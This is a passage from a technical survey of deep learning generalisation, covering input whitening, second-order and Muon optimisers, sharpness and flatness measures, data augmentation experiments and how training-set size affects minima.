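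Let X be the matrix with one training input per column and W the first layer's weights. The first layer computes Z = WX, and the rest of the network receives only Z. A gradient step of size α changes W by −α(∂L̂/∂Z)Xᵀ, so it changes Z by

−α(∂L̂/∂Z)XᵀX

The inputs appear only in XᵀX, the matrix of inner products between pairs of examples. The initial value of Z also depends on the inputs only through these inner products, because the random weights are equally likely to point in any direction. By induction, the same is true of everything the network learns. Its predictions on test inputs depend on the training labels and the inner products among all the training and test examples.

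For instance, shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way leaves the inner products unchanged. A network of this kind therefore cannot exploit which pixels are neighbours, and it does equally well, on average, with shuffled and unshuffled images.

When there are fewer examples than features, whitening gives all the examples the same length and makes the inner product of any two zero. Two pictures of cats are then no more alike than a picture of a cat and one of a lorry. If the test images are included when computing the transform (a mistake that usually inflates measured accuracy), their inner products with the training images are also zero. The predictions then contain no information about the correct test labels, so accuracy is at chance.

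Practitioners usually compute M from the training inputs alone. The training inputs still have inner products of zero with each other, so the later layers learn nothing from similarities between them. But a test input can have nonzero inner products with the training inputs. Its first-layer signals change by the sum of the changes for the training inputs, weighted by these inner products. The network can therefore interpolate between training examples, which allows some generalisation.

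With more examples than features, whitening removes only part of the usable information. Wadia and colleagues count how many numbers are enough to specify the inner products. With N examples and d features, where N is well above d, the counts are

raw inputs: Nd − d(d−1)/2

whitened inputs: at most (N − d)d

The difference is d(d+1)/2, the number of distinct entries in the second-moment matrix. For CIFAR-10 images, this difference is about 4.7 million, which is 62% of the total with 4,000 images and 3% with 50,000.

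With enough examples M is invertible, so anyone who knows M can recover the original images. Whitening therefore does not destroy this information in the ordinary sense, but the network does not have access to M, and its training provides no way to find it.

### Which patterns are learned first

The count suggests that whitening should do little harm when data are plentiful. Its effect on the order of learning can be more serious. Consider the linear model again, with the weights expressed along the principal components. With very small steps, the weight for component i after a training time t is

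wᵢ(t) = e^(−λᵢt) wᵢ(0) + (1 − e^(−λᵢt)) wᵢ*

where λᵢ is the component's eigenvalue in H and wᵢ* is the weight at the minimum. The model learns large components first. Starting from zero, at t = 3 it has covered 95% of the distance to the minimum for a component with eigenvalue 1, but only 3% for a component with eigenvalue 0.01. Whitening sets every eigenvalue to 1, so the model has covered 95% of the distance in both.

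This matters if large components contain the useful pattern and small ones contain mostly noise. If the labels have noise of variance σ², a component unrelated to the correct output eventually adds about σ²/N to the mean squared error on new data, whatever its size. At t = 3, a component with eigenvalue 0.01 has added about 0.1% of this amount with raw inputs, and 90% after whitening. Early stopping can therefore keep most of the noise out of a model trained on raw inputs, but after whitening the model learns signal and noise at the same rate.

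Wadia and colleagues tested these predictions on subsets of CIFAR-10. They trained linear models on 512 features from an untrained convolutional network, and fully connected networks on the images themselves. When there were fewer examples than features and they computed the whitening transform from both the training and test images, both types of model performed at chance. When they computed the transform from the training images alone, the models did better, but still worse than models trained on raw inputs.

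The fully connected networks were all trained to 99.9% training accuracy, so differences in test accuracy were differences in the generalisation gap. Whitening still reduced performance by 20% at the largest data set size, where there were more than ten times as many examples as features. Losing 3% of the numbers is unlikely to explain such a large drop. A nonlinear network can fit the training data perfectly in many ways, and the order in which it learns components probably affects which fit it reaches.

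The theorem does not cover convolutional networks, because their first layer processes small patches and is not fully connected. A 28-layer wide residual network still did worse on whitened images, even when there were more examples than features. Its accuracy began to recover at smaller training set sizes than that of fully connected networks. Wadia and colleagues suggest that an architecture with built-in knowledge about images can partly make up for the loss.

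However, whitening made training much faster. On large data sets, the fully connected networks needed about a hundredth as many epochs to reach the required training accuracy.

### Second-order optimisation

Second-order methods use the curvature to choose each step. Newton's method multiplies the gradient by the inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, which lengthens the step in flat directions and shortens it in steep ones. In a linear model with squared loss, Newton's method on raw inputs gives exactly the same predictions at every step as gradient descent on whitened inputs. This is because one gradient descent step on inputs whitened by the matrix M changes the equivalent raw weights by −α MᵀM times the gradient, and MᵀM is H⁻¹. Wadia and colleagues confirmed the match in their linear experiments.

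They argue that very wide networks behave similarly because they are nearly linear in their weights. The number of features that matters is then the number of weights, so second-order methods could harm generalisation even with very large data sets. In a small convolutional network, the Gauss–Newton method, a close relative of Newton's method, reached a lower training loss than gradient descent but a higher test loss. It also reached its best validation loss in about a hundredth as many steps.

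A compromise worked better than either extreme. Let B be the curvature matrix used by Gauss–Newton. The compromise multiplies the gradient by

((1 − r)B + rI)⁻¹

with r between 0 (pure Gauss–Newton) and 1 (gradient descent). The following figures show how quickly each method approaches the minimum along directions of different curvature, for the same small step size:

| Curvature | Gradient descent | r = 0.5 | Gauss–Newton |
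|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1.98 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1 |

With r = 0.5, the two steep directions train at similar speeds and the flat one trains much more slowly, so training can take larger steps without fitting the smallest components early. On 10,240 CIFAR-10 images, an r of about 0.5 gave a lower test loss than gradient descent, and every value below 1 required fewer steps. Practical second-order methods usually include an adjustment like this, so the results for pure Gauss–Newton overstate the risk of using them.

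Amari, Ba and colleagues found cases where even the extreme version helps in *When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?* (2020). They studied linear regression with more features than examples, trained until it fits the training data perfectly. Gradient descent from zero ends at the perfect fit with the smallest weights. Multiplying each gradient by the inverse of the data source's true second-moment matrix leads instead to the perfect fit with the smallest average squared output on new inputs.

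This second solution is the least affected by label noise, because it fits the noise at the training points with the least effect on predictions elsewhere. Its error due to noise approaches σ²/(γ − 1), where γ is the ratio of features to training examples, so the error approaches σ² when there are twice as many features as examples. Gradient descent does better when the labels are clean and the correct output does not depend mainly on small components. Amari and colleagues saw the same trends in neural networks trained to imitate another network.

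These results do not conflict with the argument about early stopping, because they concern models that have already fitted all the noise. They also require the true second-moment matrix, which one can estimate from a large collection of unlabelled data. With a matrix computed from the training inputs alone, the linear model takes a different path from gradient descent but reaches the same final predictions.

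### Can flatness explain these effects?

In the linear model, sharpness cannot explain why models trained on whitened inputs did worse than those trained on raw inputs. When there are more examples than features, the model has a single minimum, where its predictions are the same with raw and whitened inputs even though the Hessians can be very different. The models trained on whitened inputs did worse only before reaching this minimum.

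The whitened minimum is also ideal by some definitions of flatness. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber preferred minima that are equally flat in every direction, and Rényi sharpness is lowest when all the eigenvalues are equal. Whitening satisfies both conditions exactly but doesn't improve any prediction at the minimum.

Relative flatness corrects for the overall scale of the inputs but not for whitening. For example, if two uncorrelated features have variances of 1 and 0.01, a model that uses only the first feature, with a weight of 1, has a relative flatness of 1.01 before whitening and 2 afterwards. For a model that uses only the second feature, also with a weight of 1 before whitening, the value drops from 1.01 to 0.02. Whitening therefore appears to roughly double the sharpness of the first model and cut that of the second by a factor of about 50, although neither model's predictions change.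 Adaptive sharpness stays the same in this example, but it can change when whitening mixes correlated features.

Conversely, in the linear model that Amari and colleagues studied, all perfect fits are equally sharp, as in the case that Zhang and colleagues described, but gradient descent and its preconditioned version can reach fits that generalise very differently.

Flatness could still play a part in deep networks, where whitening may lead training to a different function. Amari and colleagues mention earlier work arguing that second-order updates tend to find sharper minima. Wadia and colleagues did not compare the sharpness of their networks, and any such comparison would have to separate the change in the learned function from the change of coordinates that whitening causes by itself.

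### Muon and equal rates of learning

Whitening photographs before training is now uncommon, but a related operation has become popular through the optimiser Muon, which DeepSeek used to train its V4 language model. The gradient for each weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called a singular value. Muon sets every strength to about 1 before taking the step, so a gradient G = UΣVᵀ, where Σ contains the singular values, becomes approximately UVᵀ.

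Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025), in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, analysed an idealised version of Muon in a linear model. Gradient descent learns the large principal components first, while the idealised Muon learns all components at the same rate until each reaches its final value. Whitening has a similar effect, but here the equal rates helped, because the small components corresponded to rare classes. On versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which some classes had 20 times as many images as others, Muon was more accurate on the rare classes and about as accurate on the common ones. The advantage was largest early in training.

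Learning components at equal rates can also do harm. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, added one bright pixel to each handwritten digit, whose position revealed the correct answer, and tested the networks on digits without it. SGD did better when the pixel was faint, because a faint pixel is a small component and SGD learns the shape of the digit first. Muon did better when the pixel was bright, because SGD then learns the pixel first, while Muon learns both together.

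They also trained small transformers to count in steps around a cycle of eight numbers. The training sequences included steps of 2 but not −2. The transformers trained with SGD learned to count in steps of −2 nearly as well as in steps of 2, while those trained with Muon did poorly on steps of −2. Both this test and the one with the pixel removed use a different kind of data from the training set, so neither measures the generalisation gap as defined here.

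Braun, Hashimoto and Imaizumi (2026), in *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent*, study models trained on data with some wrong labels and tested on correctly labelled new data from the same source. Each input is a matrix that combines a pattern shared by its class with its own noise, which a model can use to memorise a wrong label. In a simulation with 100 examples and 45% wrong labels, idealised Muon and gradient descent both fitted every training label after one step. When the noise in all the examples lay along a common direction, idealised Muon became almost perfect on new data, while gradient descent stayed near chance. When the noise pointed in many directions, gradient descent did much better. They also prove that one step of idealised Muon can fit all the wrong labels and still generalise well, but that further training can make generalisation much worse.

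Results on practical tasks are mixed too. *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026) reports that Muon had a lower validation loss than AdamW on a small language model, but that AdamW did better on a small vision transformer. The gains on language may also not come only from equalising the singular values. According to *Muon Is Theoretically Wrong For Convolutions, But Empirically Effective* (2026), Frans and colleagues found in 2025 that optimisers of this kind did better on language modelling when they also adapted to the variance of the gradient. For example, AdaMuon outperformed Muon.

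*Why Muon Outperforms Adam* (2026) finds that the loss can curve less along a Muon step than along an Adam step taken from the same weights. This may help explain why the training loss falls faster with Muon, but it does not imply that Muon ends at a flatter minimum.

In *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability*, Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues (2026) trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with Muon, Adam and SGD, using 64 runs for each, and compared the final minima. With a fixed step size, the correlation between adaptive sharpness and the generalisation gap was 0.45 to 0.69 within each optimiser. Muon's average sharpness was 0.82, compared with 1.93 for Adam and 2.06 for SGD, but its generalisation gap was not correspondingly smaller.

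When the step size decreased during training, as it usually does in practice, the correlation disappeared and the order reversed. Muon's minima were then the sharpest, at 0.71, compared with 0.56 for Adam and 0.32 for SGD. Even so, one version of Muon had the highest validation accuracy, at 94%, while Adam and SGD both reached 92%.

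## Does data augmentation close the gap by finding flatter minima?

Augmentation is one of the most effective ways to narrow the generalisation gap on images. It changes the training loss, so it could also change how sharp the minima are. In the most carefully controlled experiments, augmented networks generalised much better, but their minima measured as far sharper. This contradicts a recent theory that augmentation helps because it leads to flatter minima, although much of the extra sharpness may only reflect a looser fit to the training data.

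### The theory

A small change to a network's input can have the same effect on its output as a small change to its weights. Petzka and colleagues used this fact for a single layer, and *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (Yoo and Yoon, 2025) extends it to the whole network. In the model wx with w = 3 and x = 2, raising either w by 0.3 or x by 0.2 changes the output from 6 to 6.6. If the loss stays low when x moves by up to 0.2, it also stays low when w moves by up to 0.3. Augmentation trains the network to be right on inputs near each training example, so it should also make the loss flat around the weights.

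In a real network, let J_x and J_w be the matrices of first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs and the weights. To a first approximation, any weight change of length r has the same effect on a training example as some input change of length at most

r · σ_max(J_w) / σ_min(J_x)

where σ_max and σ_min are the largest and smallest singular values. Yoo and Yoon measured 52.56 and 0.20 on CIFAR-100, a ratio of about 260. If augmentation covers every input within a distance of 1 from each training image, the theory therefore guarantees a flat region with a radius of only about 0.004 in weight space.

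In their main theorem, a minimum is b-flat if the training loss stays exactly the same within a distance b of the weights. Without augmentation, a sufficiently flexible network could have zero loss on the training examples and a positive loss on every other input. Even a tiny change to the weights would then raise the loss, so b is zero. With augmentation, the loss must also be zero throughout a ball around each example, which rules out such a solution. So the least flat perfect fit to the augmented data is at least as flat as the least flat perfect fit to the original data.

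This compares the worst minima that exist, not the ones that training reaches. The assumptions are also hard to satisfy. The altered copies must fill a ball around each image, which for CIFAR has 3,072 dimensions, but an augmentation with a few adjustable settings, such as shift size or rotation angle, can cover only a low-dimensional part of that space. The proof also requires J_x to have full rank. With squared error, zero loss throughout the ball would require the output to be constant there, which would make J_x zero. The 0–1 loss avoids this conflict because the outputs can vary as long as the predicted class does not.

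Yoo and Yoon then derive a bound on the expected loss on data from a different source, such as blurred photographs. The bound is the sum of the loss on the augmented training data, a measure of how much the two sources differ, and a penalty that shrinks as the flat region grows. The penalty contains the number of weights divided by the number of training samples, so the penalty is above 1 for most networks and the bound guarantees nothing.

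### Five augmentations compared

The experiments are better evidence than the theorem. Yoo and Yoon trained a wide residual network with five augmentations. AugMix and PixMix blend additional images into the original, RandAugment applies randomly chosen alterations, and DeepAugment and StyleAug use other neural networks to change an image's style. The table below shows the results on CIFAR-100. The second column gives the share of altered copies within a distance of 0.5 from the original, the third gives the average loss after adding Gaussian noise to the weights, and the fourth gives a worst-case sharpness based on that of Keskar and colleagues.

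| Augmentation | Copies nearby | Loss with noisy weights | Worst-case sharpness | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.37 | 9.0 | 64.8% |
| AugMix | 9.9% | 1.87 | 8.4 | 70.4% |
| RandAugment | 3.8% | 1.67 | 8.0 | 74.2% |
| PixMix | 0.1% | 1.40 | 8.0 | 74.7% |
| DeepAugment | 0.01% | 2.38 | 13.5 | 49.3% |
| StyleAug | 0% | 3.39 | 42.8 | 38.8% |

The three augmentations that produced at least some copies close to the original gave flatter minima and higher accuracy, while the other two gave sharper minima and much lower accuracy. The same three reduced the error rate on corrupted images from 59% without augmentation to between 35% and 47%. The split was much the same on CIFAR-10.

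The ranking of the three successful augmentations, however, does not fit the theory. Yoo and Yoon write that denser coverage near the original brings a larger improvement, but PixMix had about 80 times fewer nearby copies than AugMix and did better on both ordinary and corrupted images. By a third measure, based on how much noise the weights tolerate, DeepAugment produced the flattest minimum of all, at 72 compared with 180 for no augmentation, yet its accuracy was 15 points lower than without augmentation. DeepAugment and StyleAug may have altered the small CIFAR images so heavily that the network learned too little about ordinary ones, which would explain their low accuracy without reference to flatness.

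On ImageNet, the link between flatness and accuracy mostly disappeared. PixMix gave flatter minima than no augmentation by all three measures, but test accuracy fell from 69.5% to 66.9%. All five augmentations lowered accuracy on ordinary images, although four of them improved accuracy on corrupted ones at least slightly. Yoo and Yoon ran this experiment only once and trained for 50 epochs, which may have been too few for augmentation to help.

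### Large batches with augmented data

An older experiment separates accuracy from flatness more clearly. In an appendix to their 2016 paper, Keskar and colleagues tested whether augmentation could change the loss so that large-batch training no longer ended in sharp minima. They flipped the CIFAR images, rotated them by up to 10 degrees and shifted them by up to a fifth of their width, then trained with small and large batches.

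| Network | Large-batch accuracy, original data | Large-batch accuracy, augmented | Small-batch accuracy, augmented | Large-batch sharpness, original data | Large-batch sharpness, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 77.3% | 82.5% | 83.6% | 707 | 232 |
| C2 | 87.3% | 90.3% | 89.8% | 925 | 469 |
| C3 | 46.5% | 53.0% | 54.6% | 259 | 104 |
| C4 | 57.8% | 65.9% | 63.1% | 422 | 271 |

Augmentation shrank the large-batch gap to between 1 and 1.5 points on C1 and C3, roughly eliminated it on C2 and reversed it on C4. It also lowered the sharpness of the large-batch minima by factors of 1.6 to 3.1, so these results partly support the flatness account. But the minima were still far sharper than small-batch minima usually are. On C4, the augmented large-batch network had a sharpness of 271, compared with 13 for a small-batch network trained on the original data, yet it was almost 3 points more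 accurate. Keskar and colleagues did not report the sharpness of the augmented small-batch networks, saying it was similar to the earlier figures.

They also tried adversarial training, which adds examples altered specifically to mislead the network, and found no improvement in generalisation.

### Networks with matched seeds

Sharpness varies with the initial weights and the order of the data, so the cleanest comparison keeps both the same. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, made this comparison for residual networks, VGG networks and vision transformers. For each combination of network and data set, they used ten random seeds and trained six networks from each seed for 100 epochs, with and without augmentation (random crops and flips), weight decay and SAM. These are the averages for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.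 As before, a higher relative flatness means a sharper minimum.

| Training | Gap (points) | Test accuracy | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 28.1 | 72.0% | 35 |
| Weight decay | 27.9 | 72.1% | 60 |
| SAM | 20.6 | 79.4% | 75 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 19.8 | 80.2% | 89 |
| Augmentation | 10.4 | 88.6% | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 6.9 | 90.8% | 4,971 |

The flattest networks had the largest gap, and the sharpest had the smallest. In all ten matched pairs, the augmented network was sharper than the baseline by relative flatness, by the Fisher–Rao norm and by the average change in loss after small random changes to the weights. VGG-19 and the vision transformer showed the same pattern. But weight decay also made the minima sharper on ResNet-18 without narrowing the gap significantly, so sharpness was not beneficial in itself.

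The baselines in this study were weak. Geiping and colleagues reached about 90% with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without augmentation, 18 points more than the baseline here, which used a very small step size of 0.001. Mason-Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a larger step size and smaller batches:

| Batch size, step size | Gap without augmentation | Relative flatness | Gap with augmentation | Relative flatness |
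|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256, 0.001 | 28.1 | 35 | 10.4 | 2,903 |
| 128, 0.001 | 23.3 | 28 | 9.1 | 3,735 |
| 256, 0.01 | 16.2 | 17 | 7.6 | 1,605 |
| 128, 0.01 | 15.0 | 9 | 7.5 | 2,865 |

Flatter minima went with smaller generalisation gaps in every comparison without augmentation, as the flatness account predicts, but the relationship was much less regular with augmentation. In every row, the augmented network was much sharper than the unaugmented one, yet had a smaller gap. This is another case of Simpson's paradox, like the augmentation experiment of Taleghani and colleagues, but the difference in sharpness is far larger here.

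### Is the extra sharpness only a looser fit?

With cross-entropy loss, curvature falls as a network becomes more confident, and augmented data are harder to fit. Adding the gap to the test accuracy gives the training accuracy, which was 100% for the baseline ResNet-18 and 99.0% for the augmented one. The baseline's average training loss was about 0.0001. A network that misclassifies an example gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so its loss on that example is at least ln 2, or 0.69. With 1% of the examples misclassified, the average loss is at least 0.007, or 70 times the baseline's.

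When a network fits its data well, the curvature factor p(1 − p) roughly equals the loss. Relative flatness rose 84-fold, so lower confidence could account for most or all of the increase. This is a rough estimate, because relative flatness also depends on the sizes of the weights and features, and a confident wrong answer adds a lot to the loss but little to the curvature.

The results for SAM support this explanation. Mason-Williams and colleagues varied its search radius from 0.0025 to 0.5, with a batch size of 256 and a step size of 0.001. With a radius of 0.05 or less, the networks reached 100% training accuracy and had a relative flatness of 22 to 75. With a radius of 0.25, training accuracy was about 93% and relative flatness rose to 4,876, even without augmentation. At these settings, every group of ResNet-18 networks that fitted CIFAR-10 fully had a relative flatness below 90, and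 every group that did not had one above 2,900. A very large value therefore seems to indicate an incomplete fit, whatever the cause of that incomplete fit.

A test with random labels allows a comparison at almost equal training loss. Networks that had memorised entirely random CIFAR-10 labels had a relative flatness of 47, compared with 34 for networks trained on the true labels (higher values mean sharper minima). Their training losses were 0.00011 and 0.00010. The networks that had learned nothing useful were therefore only 1.4 times as sharp, a very small difference compared with the one between augmented and unaugmented networks.

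Mason-Williams and colleagues also plotted sharpness and the gap against training loss for 240 ResNet-18 networks and 240 VGG-19 networks. They report that flatter networks tended to have smaller gaps among the unregularised networks, but not among those trained with augmentation and SAM. The plots do not show how augmentation would affect sharpness at a fixed training loss, because the augmented networks had also fitted their data less closely. Testing that would require training both kinds of network to the same loss or removing the effect of confidence before measuring sharpness.

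The main figures measure the sharpness of augmented networks on augmented images, which might have raised it. Measurements on the original images ruled this out as the explanation. Relative flatness was 2,973, compared with 2,903 on the augmented images. The average change in loss under small weight changes was 12 times lower on the original images, but still more than a thousand times the baseline's.

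Uneven gradient noise may also contribute. It led to sharper minima in the linear networks that Xu and colleagues studied. IAIFI, a US institute for research on AI and physics, suggests that augmentation affects sharpness by changing how uneven the noise is. The matched-seed experiments did not test this.

Yoo and Yoon found flatter minima on CIFAR, so the effect of augmentation on measured sharpness evidently depends on the experiment. They trained twice as long, with a step size of 0.1 and weight decay, so their augmented networks may have fitted the data more closely. They also used measures that can change when the layers are rescaled. Given these differences, the two studies don't directly contradict each other, but the matched-seed results show that augmentation can remove most of the gap without lowering measured sharpness.

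### Narrow margins and sharp minima

Mason-Williams and colleagues explain the sharper minima differently. They think sharpness reflects how complex a function the network has to learn, and that augmentation makes the function more complex by adding variety within each class. To test this on a simple problem, they arranged 100 points in two circles, one inside the other, with one class on each. They enlarged the inner circle in steps, from a single point to nine tenths the size of the outer one, leaving less and less room for the boundary between the classes. At each size, they trained 100 small networks for 300 epochs.

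Every network classified all the training and test points correctly, so the gap in accuracy was always zero. But sharpness, measured by both relative flatness and the Fisher–Rao norm, rose as the circles moved closer together. With the circles well apart and some labels randomised, the networks needed up to 20,000 epochs to fit the data, generalised worse and were sharper still, by orders of magnitude in relative flatness. A sharp minimum can therefore indicate memorisation, but it can also mean that the classes are close together.

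This is a sound objection to using a network's sharpness to score how well it generalises. It is weaker against the explanation by Huang and colleagues, in which a minimum is flat because the boundary stays away from the training points. When the circles are close together, no correct boundary can stay far from them, so that explanation also predicts sharper minima. The circles also don't test whether a flatter fit to the same data generalises better, because the data changed at every step. After a fixed 300 epochs, networks with a harder boundary to learn were probably also less confident, which would raise both measures.

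Another experiment trained a small network to reproduce seven mathematical functions of two variables. At the same training loss, its minima were sharper for some functions than for others, even when the generalisation gaps were similar. However, the functions have very different ranges. On the inputs used, the Sphere function, x² + y², never exceeds 25, while the Rosenbrock function reaches almost 25,000. Larger outputs tend to need larger weights and can increase sharpness even when the function is no more complex.

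The first version of the paper, from October 2025, concluded that the complexity of the function "governs" the geometry of the minimum. The revised version describes the causal relationship between training method, function and sharpness as unresolved, and notes that complexity lacks a precise definition.

### When a smaller gap is not a better network

On TinyImageNet, Mason-Williams and colleagues started from networks that had already been through training on ImageNet. Augmentation more than halved the gap for ResNet-18, but test accuracy hardly moved:

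| Network | Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Baseline | 99.9% | 50.3% | 49.6 |
| ResNet-18 | SAM | 100% | 53.7% | 46.3 |
| ResNet-18 | Augmentation | 70.8% | 50.8% | 20.0 |
| VGG-19 | Baseline | 100% | 60.4% | 39.6 |
| VGG-19 | Augmentation | 78.8% | 57.8% | 21.0 |

Augmentation reduced the gap for ResNet-18 by almost 30 points, but 29 of those came from lower training accuracy. SAM narrowed the gap by 3 points but gave the more accurate network. On VGG-19, augmentation nearly halved the gap but made test accuracy worse. Judged by the gap alone, augmentation would have been the better method for both networks.

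Augmentation did have other benefits. It raised ResNet-18's accuracy on corrupted images from 28.3% to 34.5% and made its predicted probabilities match its actual accuracy more closely. Mason-Williams and colleagues think the VGG-19 networks trained with augmentation had not finished training after 100 epochs, so a longer run might have raised their test accuracy.

The vision transformer on CIFAR-10 is a more extreme case. Augmentation cut its gap from 39.0 points to 1.3 and raised test accuracy from 61.0% to 72.4%. Adding SAM reduced the gap to −1.2 points but lowered test accuracy to 66.8%, so a smaller gap isn't always better. Training accuracy was lower than test accuracy, probably because it was measured on the augmented images, which are harder to classify. Gaps from studies that use augmentation are therefore comparable only if the studies measured training accuracy on the same kind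 of images.

### How many extra examples is augmentation worth?

If flatter minima are not the reason augmentation helps, the simplest explanation is that it acts like extra data. Altered copies help less than new examples, though, because copies of the same photograph are so similar. For example, a hundred shifted pictures of one dog contain no information about other breeds.

A short calculation shows what the value depends on. At any fixed setting of the weights, each training image contributes a gradient. Let V be the variance between different photographs after averaging over all their possible alterations, and A the variance between altered copies of the same photograph. Suppose also that an altered copy is as likely to turn up in new data as an original. With N photographs and k copies of each, the variance of the average gradient is

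(V + A/k) / N

With one copy of each this is (V + A)/N, and with unlimited copies it falls to V/N. Unlimited augmentation therefore has the same effect as multiplying the number of independent examples by 1 + A/V, which doubles the data if alterations account for half of the total variance. Adding more copies cannot raise the gain above this factor, whereas Yoo and Yoon's bound treats every altered copy as a new independent sample.

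By this formula, ten copies give 90% of the possible reduction in variance. In the SGD experiments of Geiping and colleagues, ten fixed copies of each image raised accuracy by 5.1 points and new alterations in every epoch raised it by 5.6, so the ten copies gave about 90% of the benefit. Such close agreement with the formula must be partly luck, since accuracy does not rise in proportion to the fall in variance.

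The calculation also shows how augmentation can narrow the gap without making the minimum flatter. In Takeuchi's estimate of the gap, Tr(H⁻¹C)/N, averaging over altered copies removes part of C, the variation in gradients between examples. If the copies are as likely as the originals, the expected H at any given weights doesn't change, so the gap shrinks while the curvature stays the same. Real augmentations only approximately meet this condition. Mirrored photographs of animals are as plausible as the originals, but mirrored text is not, and an alteration that never occurs in new data can take up a network's capacity without improving its predictions.

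## How do the amount, choice and cleaning of training data change the gap?

Adding new examples narrows the generalisation gap more reliably than adding altered copies of old ones. It also tends to make minima sharper, which is hard to reconcile with the view that flatness explains good generalisation. Cleaning and selecting the data can also help, but most of the evidence for these methods concerns accuracy rather than sharpness.

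### The volume of a minimum

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025), whose title resembles that of Dinh and colleagues' paper, Fan, Sandlund and Ko judge the flatness of a minimum by its volume. This is the size of the region around it in which the training loss stays below a threshold, usually 0.1. They estimated it in four steps:

1. Pick a random direction in weight space, scaled to the size of the weights in each part of the network.
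2. Move along it from the minimum until the training loss passes the threshold, and record the distance r.
3. Repeat this for 500 directions.
4. Average rⁿ, where n is the number of weights, and multiply by the volume of a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions.

This average depends almost entirely on the longest of the 500 distances. Fan and colleagues' main network for handwritten digits has about 235,000 weights, so a distance 1% longer than another adds about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as much to the average. The estimate therefore keeps growing as one tries more directions. It also misses any part of the region that a straight line from the minimum cannot reach without leaving the region. For these reasons, Fan and colleagues compare volumes only between networks of the same design, where the differences were usually very large. They found the same trends with 50 directions and with a threshold ten times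 lower.

Using only straight lines gives each minimum a finite volume in the network w₂·relu(w₁x), even though the whole region of low loss around the curve w₁w₂ = 1 has infinite area. The volume includes only the points that a straight line from the minimum can reach without leaving the region. Rescaling the weights stretches the plane along one axis and shrinks it by the same factor along the other. Straight lines stay straight and areas stay the same, so the minima at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) have equal volumes. When two layers have different numbers of weights, the stretching and shrinking no longer cancel, so in larger networks the scaling in step 1 has to correct for rescaling.

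### More data, sharper minima

Fan and colleagues trained networks on subsets of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, ranging from 60 examples to all 60,000. The networks trained on more digits also fitted the original 60, so the researchers could compare all the minima in the loss landscape of those 60 digits. The network trained on only those 60 had the minimum with the largest volume and the worst test accuracy, 67.5%. The network trained on all the digits had a minimum with a far smaller volume and reached 97.7% accuracy. They found the same pattern on CIFAR-10.

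So the loss landscape for 60 digits contains sharp minima that generalise very well, but training on those digits does not reach them. Fan and colleagues explain this with the volume argument, that training tends to end in the largest basins. Extra examples raise the loss in large basins that fit only the first 60 digits, until the largest basin left is one that generalises better.

When they measured each network on its own training set, the volume also shrank as the set grew. Over a thousandfold range, the longest distance was roughly proportional to a power of the number of examples:

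| Data and network | Exponent | Distance remaining after a 1,000-fold increase in data | Test accuracy, 0.1% of the data | Test accuracy, all the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | −0.18 | 28% | 67.5% | 97.7% |
| MNIST, convolutional | −0.09 | 55% | 70.5% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | −0.34 | 10% | 19.7% | 52.8% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | −0.23 | 20% | 23.0% | 75.5% |

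On each data set, the convolutional network generalised better and its minima shrank less. However, the exponents are sensitive to the method. Lowering the threshold to 0.01 changed the first exponent from −0.18 to −0.26.

Similarly, Cohen and colleagues found that the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian rose further during training when the training set was larger. *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025) lists data set size among the main influences on this rise.

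Classifying points arranged in a spiral (the "swiss roll") and arithmetic modulo 97 did not follow the pattern. Once the training set was large enough, adding more data sometimes led training to larger minima, and there was no power law. These differences in size were about as large as those between random seeds. Fan and colleagues suggest that many small minima may together take up more room than a few large ones.

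Training on modular arithmetic also produced grokking, or delayed generalisation. As training went from 500 to 5,000 epochs, the training loss hardly changed, test accuracy rose dramatically and the volume shrank steadily. Han and colleagues found the opposite in a small transformer, where the minimum was flatter, as measured by relative flatness, once the network generalised. The studies used different networks and measures, and it is unclear which difference explains the disagreement.

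These results refute the claim that, among minima that fit the same data, flatter ones generalise better. The claim may still hold for networks trained on the same data. In the same experiments, SAM and small batches both gave larger volumes and better test accuracy. The sharp minima that generalised well were found by training with thousands of extra examples, and none of the training methods found such minima without them.

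The results are also consistent with the PAC-Bayes bound. Its penalty depends on KL/N, and KL grows with the square of the ratio between the weights' size and the width of the noise they tolerate. If this width shrinks in proportion to the longest distance in the table, 1,000 times as much data makes KL about 13 times larger for the fully connected network on MNIST, but KL/N about 80 times smaller. The bound therefore becomes tighter although the minimum is sharper. More data can compensate for a loss of flatness, so comparing sharpness across training sets of different sizes is a poor way to predict which network will generalise better.

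### The shape of the data

How much flatness guarantees about the generalisation gap also depends on where the inputs lie. Liang, Qiao and colleagues showed that it guarantees very little when inputs fill a high-dimensional ball, because each hidden unit can separate a few points near the surface from the rest. *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (Liang, Cloninger and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to other shapes. It again studies two-layer ReLU networks and counts a solution as flat if its sharpness is within the 2/α limit.

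If all the inputs lie on a sphere, a flat solution may still fail to generalise. A plane can separate any one point on a sphere from all the others, so a network can fit any labels by using one hidden unit for each of the N training examples. With labels between −1 and 1, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of this network's training loss is at most 1 + 3/N, so the solution counts as flat for any step size up to nearly 2. Whitening can place the inputs on a sphere when there are fewer examples than features.

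Inputs that lie along a few straight lines are much harder to memorise. A plane crosses a line at only one point, and a hidden unit is then active on everything to one side of that point. It usually responds to many examples, so a large weight on it adds a lot of curvature. For data made up of flat m-dimensional pieces, the bound on the generalisation gap shrinks as

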